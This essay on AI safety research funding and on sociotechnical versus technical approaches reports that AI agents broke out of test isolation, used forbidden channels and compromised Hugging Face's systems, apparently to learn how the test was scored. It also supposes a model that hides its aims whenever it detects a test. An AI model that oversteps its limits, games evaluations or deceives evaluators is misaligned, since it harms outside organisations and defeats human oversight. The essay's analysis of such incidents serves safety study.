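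Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a similar testing scheme in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), with three layers: what the model can do, what happens when people interact with it, and what its wide use does to society. For the medical chatbots Michael Inzlicht is studying, the first layer would cover the accuracy of the advice. The second would cover whether patients follow bad advice because it sounds caring, and the third whether clinics start replacing nurses with chatbots. A model could do well on the first layer and badly on the other two. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* takes the same view of model evaluations, and adds that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the companies that build the models.

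Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim mainly to misuse and allowed for exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. They added that many developers reasonably block all nude images. The correction makes the case for refusal depend on how many people would lose something they need, rather than on principle. Refusal is a good defence for nude images because few people would, but a poor one for email because many would.

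In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) came close to this position, arguing that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) called the two sides upstream and downstream safety. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety deals with what a model might do in any application, including its ability to evade human control.

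The argument from use is strong once a model is deployed in a particular setting, and weaker before then. A tendency to evade control would be dangerous in a clinic, a bank or a laboratory, so it makes sense to test a model for that tendency before anyone decides where to use it. Some of the essay's evidence is also dated. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly released models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for vulnerabilities, but they were writing about the models of early 2024. Two years later, AI agents were breaking into companies without a human attacker directing them.

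The argument supports social research only when the missing information concerns people, as it does in the second and third of Weidinger's layers. An email scanner, for example, is outside the model, but building one is still engineering work.

### Engineers cannot settle whose risks count

In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. Edinburgh Futures Institute complained in a blog post that the taskforce was looking almost entirely for technical experts. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Data & Society's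 *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* describes Lazar and Nelson's main concerns as the accountability of companies and the range of people whose values count.

The argument's two main premises are that making AI safer involves choosing between harms that fall on different people, and that technical knowledge alone cannot settle those choices. For example, a filter for abusive messages might have a strict setting that catches 95 per cent of the abuse but wrongly blocks 4 per cent of harmless messages, and a loose setting that catches 80 per cent and wrongly blocks 1 per cent. An engineer can measure these rates and perhaps build a filter that improves on both, but no measurement can settle how many harmless messages it is acceptable to block in order to stop one abusive message. The choice also affects some groups more than others. If most of the wrongly blocked messages come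 from speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, whose language some models misread as offensive, the strict setting gives other users more protection by blocking more of those speakers' harmless messages.

Both premises seem right. They imply that somebody must make these choices in a way the public can accept, but not that social scientists should make them. A political scientist has no more authority than an engineer to decide how much abuse people should put up with. Researchers can find out what the affected people want, notice who has been left out, and design procedures that organised groups cannot easily manipulate, which is the aim of Clemens Possnig's project on voting.

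Lazar and Nelson's use of "only" is harder to defend. Almost everyone agrees that a model should neither help start a pandemic nor resist being switched off. Those dangers are hard to prevent for reasons other than disagreement over values, although people may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing them.

Irving and Askell suggested that an AI system that recognises political disagreement could do nothing or leave the matter to human discussion. This is sensible when the alternative is an irreversible act, but in ordinary use doing nothing often favours one side. For example, a chatbot that will not tell a patient about a lawful but controversial treatment in practice favours those who oppose it.

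### Accidents come from organisations

System safety is an engineering tradition that explains accidents by failures of control across a whole organisation, not only by broken parts. In February 2025, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied it to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published the week before. Dobbe argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the experts had confused safety with reliability. Engineers can test a part's reliability in isolation by checking that it does what its specification requires, but safety depends on how all the parts, including people and work rules, behave together.

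A system can therefore be safe even when its parts are unreliable. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast rarely endangers a flight. A system can also be unsafe when its parts are reliable. Dobbe described an accurate facial-recognition system used by someone who wants to persecute a minority. That example is less convincing because it involves deliberate harm, which narrower definitions of safety exclude.

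Dobbe found the same confusion in the experts' definitions. The experts counted a model, its interface and its content filters as a system but left out the people using it, and they defined safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs. They recommended system safety in the chapter on managing risk, but not in their summary. Dobbe argued that no one can say whether a model is safe without knowing what it will be used for. He therefore called safe general-purpose AI a contradiction in terms, and advised many users, such as hospitals and airlines, to prefer simpler models built for one purpose.

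Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, support the argument with past disasters. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, replacing speed with AUC (area under the curve), a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another, such as abusive messages from harmless ones. Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons, which they say other industries learned after great harm and AI developers have yet to learn.

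| Lesson | Past case | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Knowledge of the temperatures at which *Challenger*'s rocket seals were safe did not govern the decision to launch | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives override caution | Boeing cited a subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers cannot veto them |
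| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety work from its overhaul | Companies invoke an "AI race" and release unfinished products |
| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model's assumptions after an internal test revealed a weakness | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | At Chernobyl, operators said that they had followed procedure | Filters and certificates stand in for governance |
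| The last person in the chain gets the blame | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018 | A nurse takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's error |

Chernobyl is a poor example of an accident with sound parts, because its control rods had a design flaw that could briefly raise the reactor's power when operators inserted them. The Boeing case is a better example, because a subsystem with a good record in one aircraft contributed to fatal crashes in another, where it worked differently and pilots had not been told how.

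The method also has a problem that better cases would not fix. Kroll and colleagues start from disasters and look back for causes, which makes rush, optimism and unwelcome warnings easy to find. Many companies that never have a disaster are rushed and optimistic too. Without comparing them with the disaster cases, nobody can say how much danger each factor adds.

They give better evidence for some of their recommendations. They advise organisations to appoint critics who look for ways a project could fail, but note experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect because colleagues knew the dissent was not sincere. The critic needs information, protection and real influence over the decision. They also recommend recording who decided what and why, so that investigators can trace a failure, and holding a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and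 lists the reasons. They warn that paperwork can become a ritual, and that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more study.

Kroll and colleagues take their most useful precedent from the technology industry. Large internet companies use an error budget to keep complicated services running. If managers promise that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company delays new features until the service is stable again. Because managers accepted the limit in advance, an engineer who wants a delay does not have to persuade them each time. But the promise serves the company's own interests, since downtime drives customers away. Kroll and colleagues think regulators have to impose the limit where a harm falls on outsiders and costs the company little.

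### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models went beyond the limits of an internal cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (models working on tasks with little supervision) took part in the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

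The models were partly at fault in the OpenAI case. OpenAI acknowledged that they had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks by communicating through forbidden channels and exploiting weaknesses in shared systems. Causing harm does not seem to have been their goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would help pass the test. METR concluded in August that their main goal was to find out how the test was scored. In either case, a model aligned with its developer's intentions would have stayed inside the limits.

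The rest of the fault was OpenAI's. It ran the models under reduced safeguards, and its isolation failed. The behaviour behind the attack had appeared more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that guardrails already in use in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Hugging Face also reacted before OpenAI did. When OpenAI asked it to cancel the access credentials, Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which cites a presentation by OpenAI.

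OpenAI described the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. In response, it promised tighter security for its research systems, closer monitoring of the reasoning models write as they work, more alignment training and a central process for responding to incidents. Most of these measures are technical, but the failure to act on earlier warnings was not a technical problem.

The incident supports the fourth argument in part. As with *Challenger*, warnings existed but did not change what the organisation did. However, the models themselves behaved badly, so this was not a case of sound parts in a bad system. The incident also supports a point Kroll and colleagues make about calculating risk. Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 1 of 100 tests and the isolation fails in 1 of 10. Multiplying the two gives a breach in 1 of 1,000 tests. But a model that oversteps may also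 search for a way out, and if it succeeds half the time, a breach occurs in 1 of 200 tests. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and a capable model can make one cause the other.

Outsiders know much more about what the models did than about how the organisation acted. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings had begun in May, so the account of how staff handled them comes mainly from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger* helped to explain why NASA came to accept a known defect. A similar study of an AI developer would need interviews and internal messages. None of CIFAR's eight projects, as announced, examines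 how a developer runs its tests or handles warnings.

### Whether technical work should come first

Some dangers may leave social scientists with little to do until technical researchers have made progress. For example, a capable model might acquire an aim its developer never intended and behave well whenever it detects a test. Raters would approve of its answers, users would be satisfied, and a review board that demanded evidence of safety would receive a long list of passed tests. Better management would not expose the hidden aim, because managers would have no instrument that could detect it. Technical researchers would first have to learn to read such aims from a model's internal workings, or to train models that do not form them.

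*Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a post by a cognitive scientist, describes direct technical or theoretical work as the best way to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and urges social scientists who can do such work to switch to it. It encourages others to enter policy and governance, but expresses doubt that another 30 top researchers should go into surveys of AI experts and similar studies. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises many policy proposals for ignoring what it would take, technically, to build powerful AI safely. For example, a law that requires developers to pass a safety test achieves little if no one knows how to write the test.

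The system-safety writers do not fully answer this. Dobbe would keep models that nobody understands out of safety-critical work, which protects a hospital but not a developer whose model escapes during testing. Kroll and colleagues decline to discuss risks from hypothetical future AI, arguing that such risks distract from existing systems. That position was easier to defend before AI agents started breaking into companies on their own, although nothing published about the July incident shows that those agents had hidden aims.

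Kroll and colleagues have a better reply when they ask what use a test is if managers release a product that fails it. An instrument that detected hidden aims would protect people only if someone had to act on the result. Most advocates of non-technical work want technical research too. Narayanan and Kapoor denied that red teaming and alignment were useless, and Data & Society (2024) wrote that its case for humanities and social-science expertise was not meant to devalue technical work.

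The remaining disagreement is over where the next grant should go. CIFAR could have funded about six more alignment grants, at C$165,000 each, with the money it spent on its eight social-science and humanities awards. None of the four arguments shows which use of the money would have reduced risk more.

Time pressure appears to favour technical work, and the British taskforce hired accordingly. The chatbots that CIFAR's teams study may be obsolete when the teams first report in 2027. An error rate goes out of date with the model it describes, but a finding that patients trust a caring tone too much could outlast several generations of chatbot. Dobbe observed that new industries have often taken decades to establish safety norms, which is a reason to start early but also to doubt that the norms will arrive in time. Other changes are quick. OpenAI already had guardrails that would have flagged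 the July attack, while a reliable way to align a model may be years away.

### How much "safety" should cover

Critics also object that the word "sociotechnical" excludes almost nothing. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* uses it for work that recognises that AI systems are embedded in larger systems of people and technology, which is true of every AI system in use. If everything in those larger systems is in scope, "safety" can expand to include any social problem that AI affects.

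*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) collected several complaints of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair, because they are different problems. He also guessed that people working on bias were stretching the term to kill off efforts to prevent extinction, though Albergotti reported no evidence for that. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, said the confusion helped people who wanted to promote diversity. Albergotti himself drew a comparison with the US workplace safety agency, which he argued would do all its work less well and make more political enemies if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

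Nelson told Albergotti that the critics had the history backwards. She said academics and company trust-and-safety teams had always used a broad definition, and the British government narrowed it in 2023 to technical questions about future systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the broad definition on other grounds. It counts any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work, and argues for judging each effort on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between them. Some people who work on present-day harms dislike the word "safety". Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, questioned whether it was the right basis for policy on those harms.

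Neither side's history settles the matter, since a word can change its meaning for good reasons. In practice, judging every effort on its merits is difficult because it requires some way to weigh an unfair loan against a small chance of catastrophe. A broad definition doesn't provide one. Separate names don't either, but they at least show which problem a grant is meant to address. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, recommended naming the problem, so that someone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. Most of CIFAR's eight project descriptions are that specific, but its phrase for the whole programme, "sociotechnical challenges", is not.

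## How much public money and research effort the field receives

CIFAR's eight awards fill a gap only if other funders have left one. One can look for a gap by measuring government spending, published papers, or the number of people doing the research. Estimates vary widely, mainly because the people making them disagree about which research counts as AI safety.

### The British systemic safety grants

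The UK AI Security Institute runs the closest foreign equivalent to CIFAR's round, the Systemic Safety Grants Programme. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that the risks to people depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model, and that research on them should begin before more advanced models arrive. Peter Kyle, then technology minister, gave a more commercial reason in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. He wanted to speed up the adoption of AI and thought this required public trust. The Canadian government later also linked AI adoption to public trust.

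The programme started with £4 million, which the government planned to raise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Its rules exclude work on the models themselves. To address misinformation, for example, a team could apply to help people recognise trustworthy content even when AI output is unreliable, but not to train a model to make fewer factual errors, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*. Gauthier Gidel's automated search for weaknesses in LLMs, which CIFAR funded in 2025, would probably have been ineligible.

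More than 300 teams applied, and 20 won grants of up to £200,000, a success rate of about one in fifteen. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council led the evaluation with Innovate UK, a public funding body that supports business innovation. Britain also has a research council for economics and social science, but the institute does not mention it.

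Although the programme bars work on models, only five of its 20 projects are plainly about people and organisations, judging by their titles and the institute's short descriptions. They include Gina Neff's study of how workplaces can counter AI risks and a project at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, on disinformation that could cause public disorder during a security incident. Six are plainly about software, such as a system for running AI models on confidential data. The other nine are mixed or hard to place. In one of these, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on how AI should handle choices in which neither option is better. If every team received the maximum, the five projects on people and organisations would cost £1 million, and adding all nine uncertain ones would bring the total to £2.8 million.

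The AI Security Institute also has a Challenge Fund, which offers grants of the same size for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Through the fund, it invites researchers anywhere in the world to work on evaluations and mitigations, which are mostly technical.

### Humanities money under other names

Britain funds humanities research on AI through Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme that does not have "safety" in its title. BRAID has a planned budget of £15.9 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), according to UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*. At about C$1.80 to the pound, that is about C$29 million, slightly more than the Canadian government gave CIFAR for its whole AI safety programme, including technical work.

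Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor run BRAID from the University of Edinburgh, with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* lists ten short projects, costing £2.2 million in total, on what responsible AI means in fields such as policing and education. It also lists 25 fellowships that place researchers with organisations including Microsoft and Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* reports that a round of fellowships cost £2.4 million. Three "demonstrator" projects received a further £3.5 million, an average of nearly £1.2 million each, which is about 15 times the most that one of CIFAR's SSH teams could receive.

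Not all of this money goes to safety, even if safety is defined broadly. The three demonstrators deal with live music, the arts and the environmental governance of AI, and CIFAR's co-directors had excluded environmental effects from their programme. BRAID also commissioned seven artworks for an exhibition in Edinburgh, and one of its stated aims is to encourage public conversation about a good future with AI, "not just harm reduction". But a BRAID project on policing could easily address the same question as a CIFAR project, such as who is accountable when an officer relies on a machine and makes a bad decision.

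Two further AHRC schemes have nearly opposite rules. Its joint call with the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, was for research on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. UKRI's *AHRC BRAID DOT* says that projects must take a humanities approach and must not develop new AI tools or algorithms, so a linguist who wanted to retrain a chatbot to understand a dialect could not apply. That linguist could apply to the joint scheme with the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada (SSHRC), through which AHRC wanted humanists to help build AI. In UKRI's *Expressions of interest*, the two councils ruled out ethical analysis of finished systems that does not affect how developers design or train them, so a philosopher who wanted to assess an existing chatbot could apply only to the call with NEH.

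The British-Canadian scheme is a sandpit, a workshop where researchers form teams and devise projects. The councils sought 60 participants without ready-made teams or ideas, and held the three-day workshop in Montréal in February 2026. SSHRC's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpit*, an entry in the Canadian government's register of grants, records C$2,863 to support participation. Larger grants follow the workshop, and the councils first planned to fund up to four projects but later raised the limit to five. According to UKRI's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits*, each project can receive up to C$200,000 for its Canadian members and £125,000 from AHRC for its British ones, and must begin by 1 October 2026.

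The sandpit's subject is "interpretive technologies", AI systems that can handle ambiguity and more than one cultural point of view. The councils' case for it closely resembles CIFAR's argument about cultural material, and Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin's plan to bring social context into a model's reasoning would have suited either call. The Canadian half of the budget, C$1 million, is about what CIFAR spent on its eight SSH projects, but a search limited to grants with "safety" in the title would miss the sandpit.

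### The American grants and their cancellation

NEH began its own programme in October 2023. NEH's *Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* describes the programme as a response to President Biden's executive order on AI and lists safety and security among its themes, along with truth, trust, democracy, privacy and civil rights. The programme's largest grants, of up to $750,000, were for new university research centres.

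In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. One was a $491,863 grant for a centre at the University of Richmond that was to connect 15 colleges across the south-eastern United States. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the centre's organisers had worked on it for two years and expected to open it that autumn. The University of Oklahoma lost a $498,129 grant, which affected its planned AI centre, according to OU Daily.

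The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, was looking for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), not for research on AI. Two DOGE staff members asked ChatGPT to say in under 120 characters whether each project related "at all to DEI", without defining the term. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. She rejected the government's argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). She ordered officials to withdraw the termination letters but did not require them to pay the money at once (The Spokesman-Review, *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*).

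NEH still funded work on the subject after the cancellations. That summer, it gave Georgetown University $500,000 for an AI research centre, plus $250,000 in matching funds (NEH, 2025). It then invited more applications, with $2.5 million set aside for an expected five centres, in a call that closed on 27 August 2025 (NEH, 2025). The joint call with AHRC also went ahead, although applications had been due less than two weeks before the cancellations. UKRI reports that seven British-American projects won funding in 2025, but not how much of the money came from NEH.

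The American case therefore shows how exposed this research is to politics, but it is weak evidence that the US government neglects AI as a subject for the humanities. The centres at Richmond and Oklahoma lost their funding because it came from a general humanities agency, which the administration was cutting for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What the money adds up to

| Scheme | Public money | Awards | The funder's name for the subject |
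|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's SSH projects | Over C$1 million | 8 | Sociotechnical challenges in AI safety |
| UK systemic safety grants | £4 million at first | 20 | Systemic AI safety |
| BRAID | £15.9 million | At least 45 | Responsible AI |
| AHRC and SSHRC sandpit | £625,000 and C$1 million | Up to 5 | Interpretive technologies |
| NEH centres, 2025 call | $2.5 million | About 5 | Ethical, legal and societal implications |

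The total depends heavily on which labels in the table's last column are counted. If only social research that its funder calls safety is included, the total is about C$3 million, covering CIFAR's eight projects and the five clearest British ones. If everything in the table except the six British software projects is included, the total is about C$40 million, roughly 14 times as much, taking the US dollar as C$1.40.

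Both figures cover schemes that last from 18 months to more than six years, so neither is a yearly budget. Even the larger one is an underestimate of funding for social research on AI as a whole, because research councils also award ordinary grants to sociologists, lawyers and economists who study AI, and these do not appear in any special programme. Private foundations also pay for some of the work. Schmidt Sciences, for example, supports scholars as well as engineers through its AI2050 programme.

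Technical research still receives much more money. Canada's contribution to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is alone nearly four times the C$40 million. But a smaller budget does not prove that social research is neglected, because LawZero needs expensive computing, whereas a philosopher needs a salary and a library. Better evidence of a shortage would be the number of good proposals that funders turned down. The British institute rejected about 280 applications, including 62 that reached its shortlist, but it has not said how many came from social scientists or how many it would have funded with a larger budget.

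### Counting papers

Two recent studies have measured the research literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to know whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain three things:

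- a term for AI or machine learning;
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- a word about some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete".

The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added another 117. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, the researchers kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risk each addressed and the method it used.

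The most common of the eight categories of risk was "noise and outliers", as when a few corrupted pixels make a program misread a photograph. The second was the lack of ways to monitor a system, including the difficulty of seeing why it reached a decision. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which covers machines that resist correction or rewrite their own goals. This category includes the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than its popular image, and continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and software safe.

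The papers' methods are more relevant to CIFAR's case. The largest group developed new algorithms and tested them on data. The next largest simulated software agents, followed by papers offering frameworks for analysing a system's weaknesses. Purely philosophical papers were the smallest group. The list has no category for experiments on people, economic models, legal analysis or history. Yet when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the words that appear together in titles and abstracts, the largest cluster concerned humans, health, society, trust and accountability. Many technical researchers evidently give social reasons for developing algorithms.

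The search was bound to leave out most social science on AI safety, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the field lacks such work. For example, a paper from Michael Inzlicht's project on medical chatbots with a caring tone might use the words "empathy", "trust" and "advice" but never "safe", "robust" or "aligned", in which case the search would miss it. Even if the search found the paper, it could fail two of the three tests for inclusion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and papers tied to one field of application without wider lessons.

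The search terms also help explain why noise and outliers were the most common risk in the sample. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if a few bad data points do not greatly change its results, so a search for that word will find many papers on the subject, whether or not their authors consider themselves safety researchers. Existential risk was likely to be rare in the sample because much of the discussion about it takes place in preprints (papers released before peer review) and online forums, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that they had left out most preprints and all forum posts. They also searched less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, before most experiments on chatbots and voters had been published in journals.

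Despite these objections, the review found hundreds of papers on other safety topics, which is enough to show that safety research covers more than existential risk. Readers cannot tell from the review how much social research exists. AHRC, the main public funder of the humanities in Britain, helped pay for the review, so it is an example of AI safety research that a search for safety funding could miss.

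### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether researchers on AI safety and AI ethics work together. They took safety to mean control, robustness and long-term risk, and ethics to mean fairness, accountability and present harm. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 computer-science conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check whether each match was relevant. That left 6,442 papers, about 6 per cent of the total.

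Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper that matched only safety keywords scored 1 and counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and anything in between counted as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers combined.

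| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

By this count, ethics is at least as large as safety. But many ethics papers at these conferences are technical, so even if they are counted as AI safety, they don't show that non-technical concerns make up about half of the field. For example, a new algorithm that makes loan decisions fairer is work on the AI system, even if its purpose is social.

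Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Of safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and of ethics researchers' collaborations, 68.2 per cent were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide lowers the figure for each group but counts only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between two safety authors, the percentages imply about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 across the divide. That makes 177 out of 213 within a camp, or 83 per cent. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, the share would have been about half, so they did favour partners from their own camp.

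But this calculation has no category for mixed authors, who are the majority of those with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded them or assigned each of them to one side. The 83 per cent figure makes the field look sharply divided, but if mixed authors were excluded, it describes only people who had already chosen a side. The mixed category has the opposite fault. It makes the field look thoroughly mixed, because a single ethics keyword is enough to put a lifelong safety researcher in it.

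Roytburg and Miller's other evidence points to a weaker division. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of safety and ethics researchers, found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of these chains, and concluded that contact between the camps depends on a handful of people. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few very prolific authors connecting everybody else. The length of the chains is better evidence of a division, since 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five links or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

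Roytburg and Miller suggested that the division arises because some ethics researchers think talk of extinction distracts attention and money from people whom AI already harms, while some engineers think demands for justice are too vague to build into a model. They did not test either explanation, and their data could also reflect researchers' usual habit of writing with colleagues who have the same training and work on the same problem. Without a similar figure for, say, robotics and computer vision, nobody can tell whether 83 per cent is unusual. Roytburg and Miller also wrote that the camps stay apart despite a large overlap in subject matter, but fewer than one paper in ten matched keywords from both lists.

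For CIFAR's purposes, the study's greatest limitation is its reliance on conferences. Economists, lawyers, historians and psychologists mostly publish in journals and books, which Roytburg and Miller did not collect. They measured a division within computer science, between people who attend many of the same conferences. The gap between any of those people and a historian is probably wider, but measuring it would require a different study.

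### Counting people

Estimates of how many people work in the field are even rougher. One analyst listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each employs. Two people who each spend half their working week on safety count as one FTE. The estimated totals were about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work in 2022, rising to about 600 and 500 in 2025.

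If these numbers are roughly right, non-technical work grew fivefold and rose from 25 to 45 per cent of the total, while technical research doubled. Some of the growth may come from a more complete list, because the analyst updated the data as well as the estimates. Unlike technical research, "non-technical work" can include advising governments and campaigning, so the figure of 500 is not a count of social scientists.

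Counting by organisation also misses academics in ordinary departments who spend part of their time on safety. If each of CIFAR's eight SSH teams had two people who spent half their week on the project, they would add eight FTEs, or less than 2 per cent of the non-technical total. A list of AI safety organisations might well include none of them.

Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose conference papers matched only safety keywords, 16 times the number of technical FTEs estimated for 2025. The two figures are compatible because the FTE figure estimates how many people have made AI safety their job, while the author count is closer to how many have ever worked on it. Most of those authors appeared on only one relevant paper in six years, perhaps as students who then moved to another subject, and many would describe themselves as working on machine learning rather than safety.

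### Neglect, separation or different names

Much of the apparent shortage comes from funders using different names for the same work. An experiment on chatbots and voters could count as AI safety at CIFAR, systemic safety at the British institute, responsible AI at BRAID, and political science at an ordinary research council. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably have excluded it, Roytburg and Miller would have found it only if it had appeared at a computer-science conference, and whether the headcount included the researchers would depend on their employer. A funder who looked at only one of these counts could conclude that nobody was doing such work.

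There is also real separation, at least within computer science, and renaming things would not end it. A sociologist who has spent 20 years studying how hospitals handle errors may know a great deal that would help a developer of medical chatbots, but the developer will gain little from it if the two never meet, whatever the sociologist's work is called. This gives funders a reason to pay for mixed teams, as CIFAR did when it awarded points for multidisciplinarity and as AHRC and SSHRC did by requiring humanists to work with AI researchers. Joint grants may not lead to lasting collaboration, since researchers can share a budget and still write separate papers.

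The argument that research is neglected is weaker for the social sciences and humanities as a whole, because BRAID alone is a substantial programme and non-technical work seems to have grown faster than technical research since 2022. It is stronger for particular questions, especially those that require access to frontier AI companies. One such question is how a developer investigates an AI accident and learns from it, which became pressing after the test incidents of July 2026. Only one of the 28 projects in CIFAR's SSH round and the British systemic safety round is plainly about this. In that project, Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI failures and spread the lessons, with a grant of at most £200,000.

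## Experiments on persuasion and misinformation

The study of how chatbots change people's minds already has a large experimental literature, unlike the investigation of AI accidents, and three of CIFAR's eight projects will add to it. The main experiments so far had more than 90,000 participants in total, and they leave little doubt that a chatbot can shift opinions in one conversation. Researchers know much less about what happens when people talk to chatbots regularly, or about what would protect people from misleading ones.

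### How a survey experiment measures persuasion

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers recruit participants, usually through a company that pays people to answer surveys, and ask them how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a treatment group, whose chatbot has instructions to argue for the statement, or to a control group, whose chatbot talks about something unrelated.
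3. After the conversation, everyone rates the statement again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's, usually after adjusting for small differences in where the groups started.
5. Weeks or months later, they ask the same people again.

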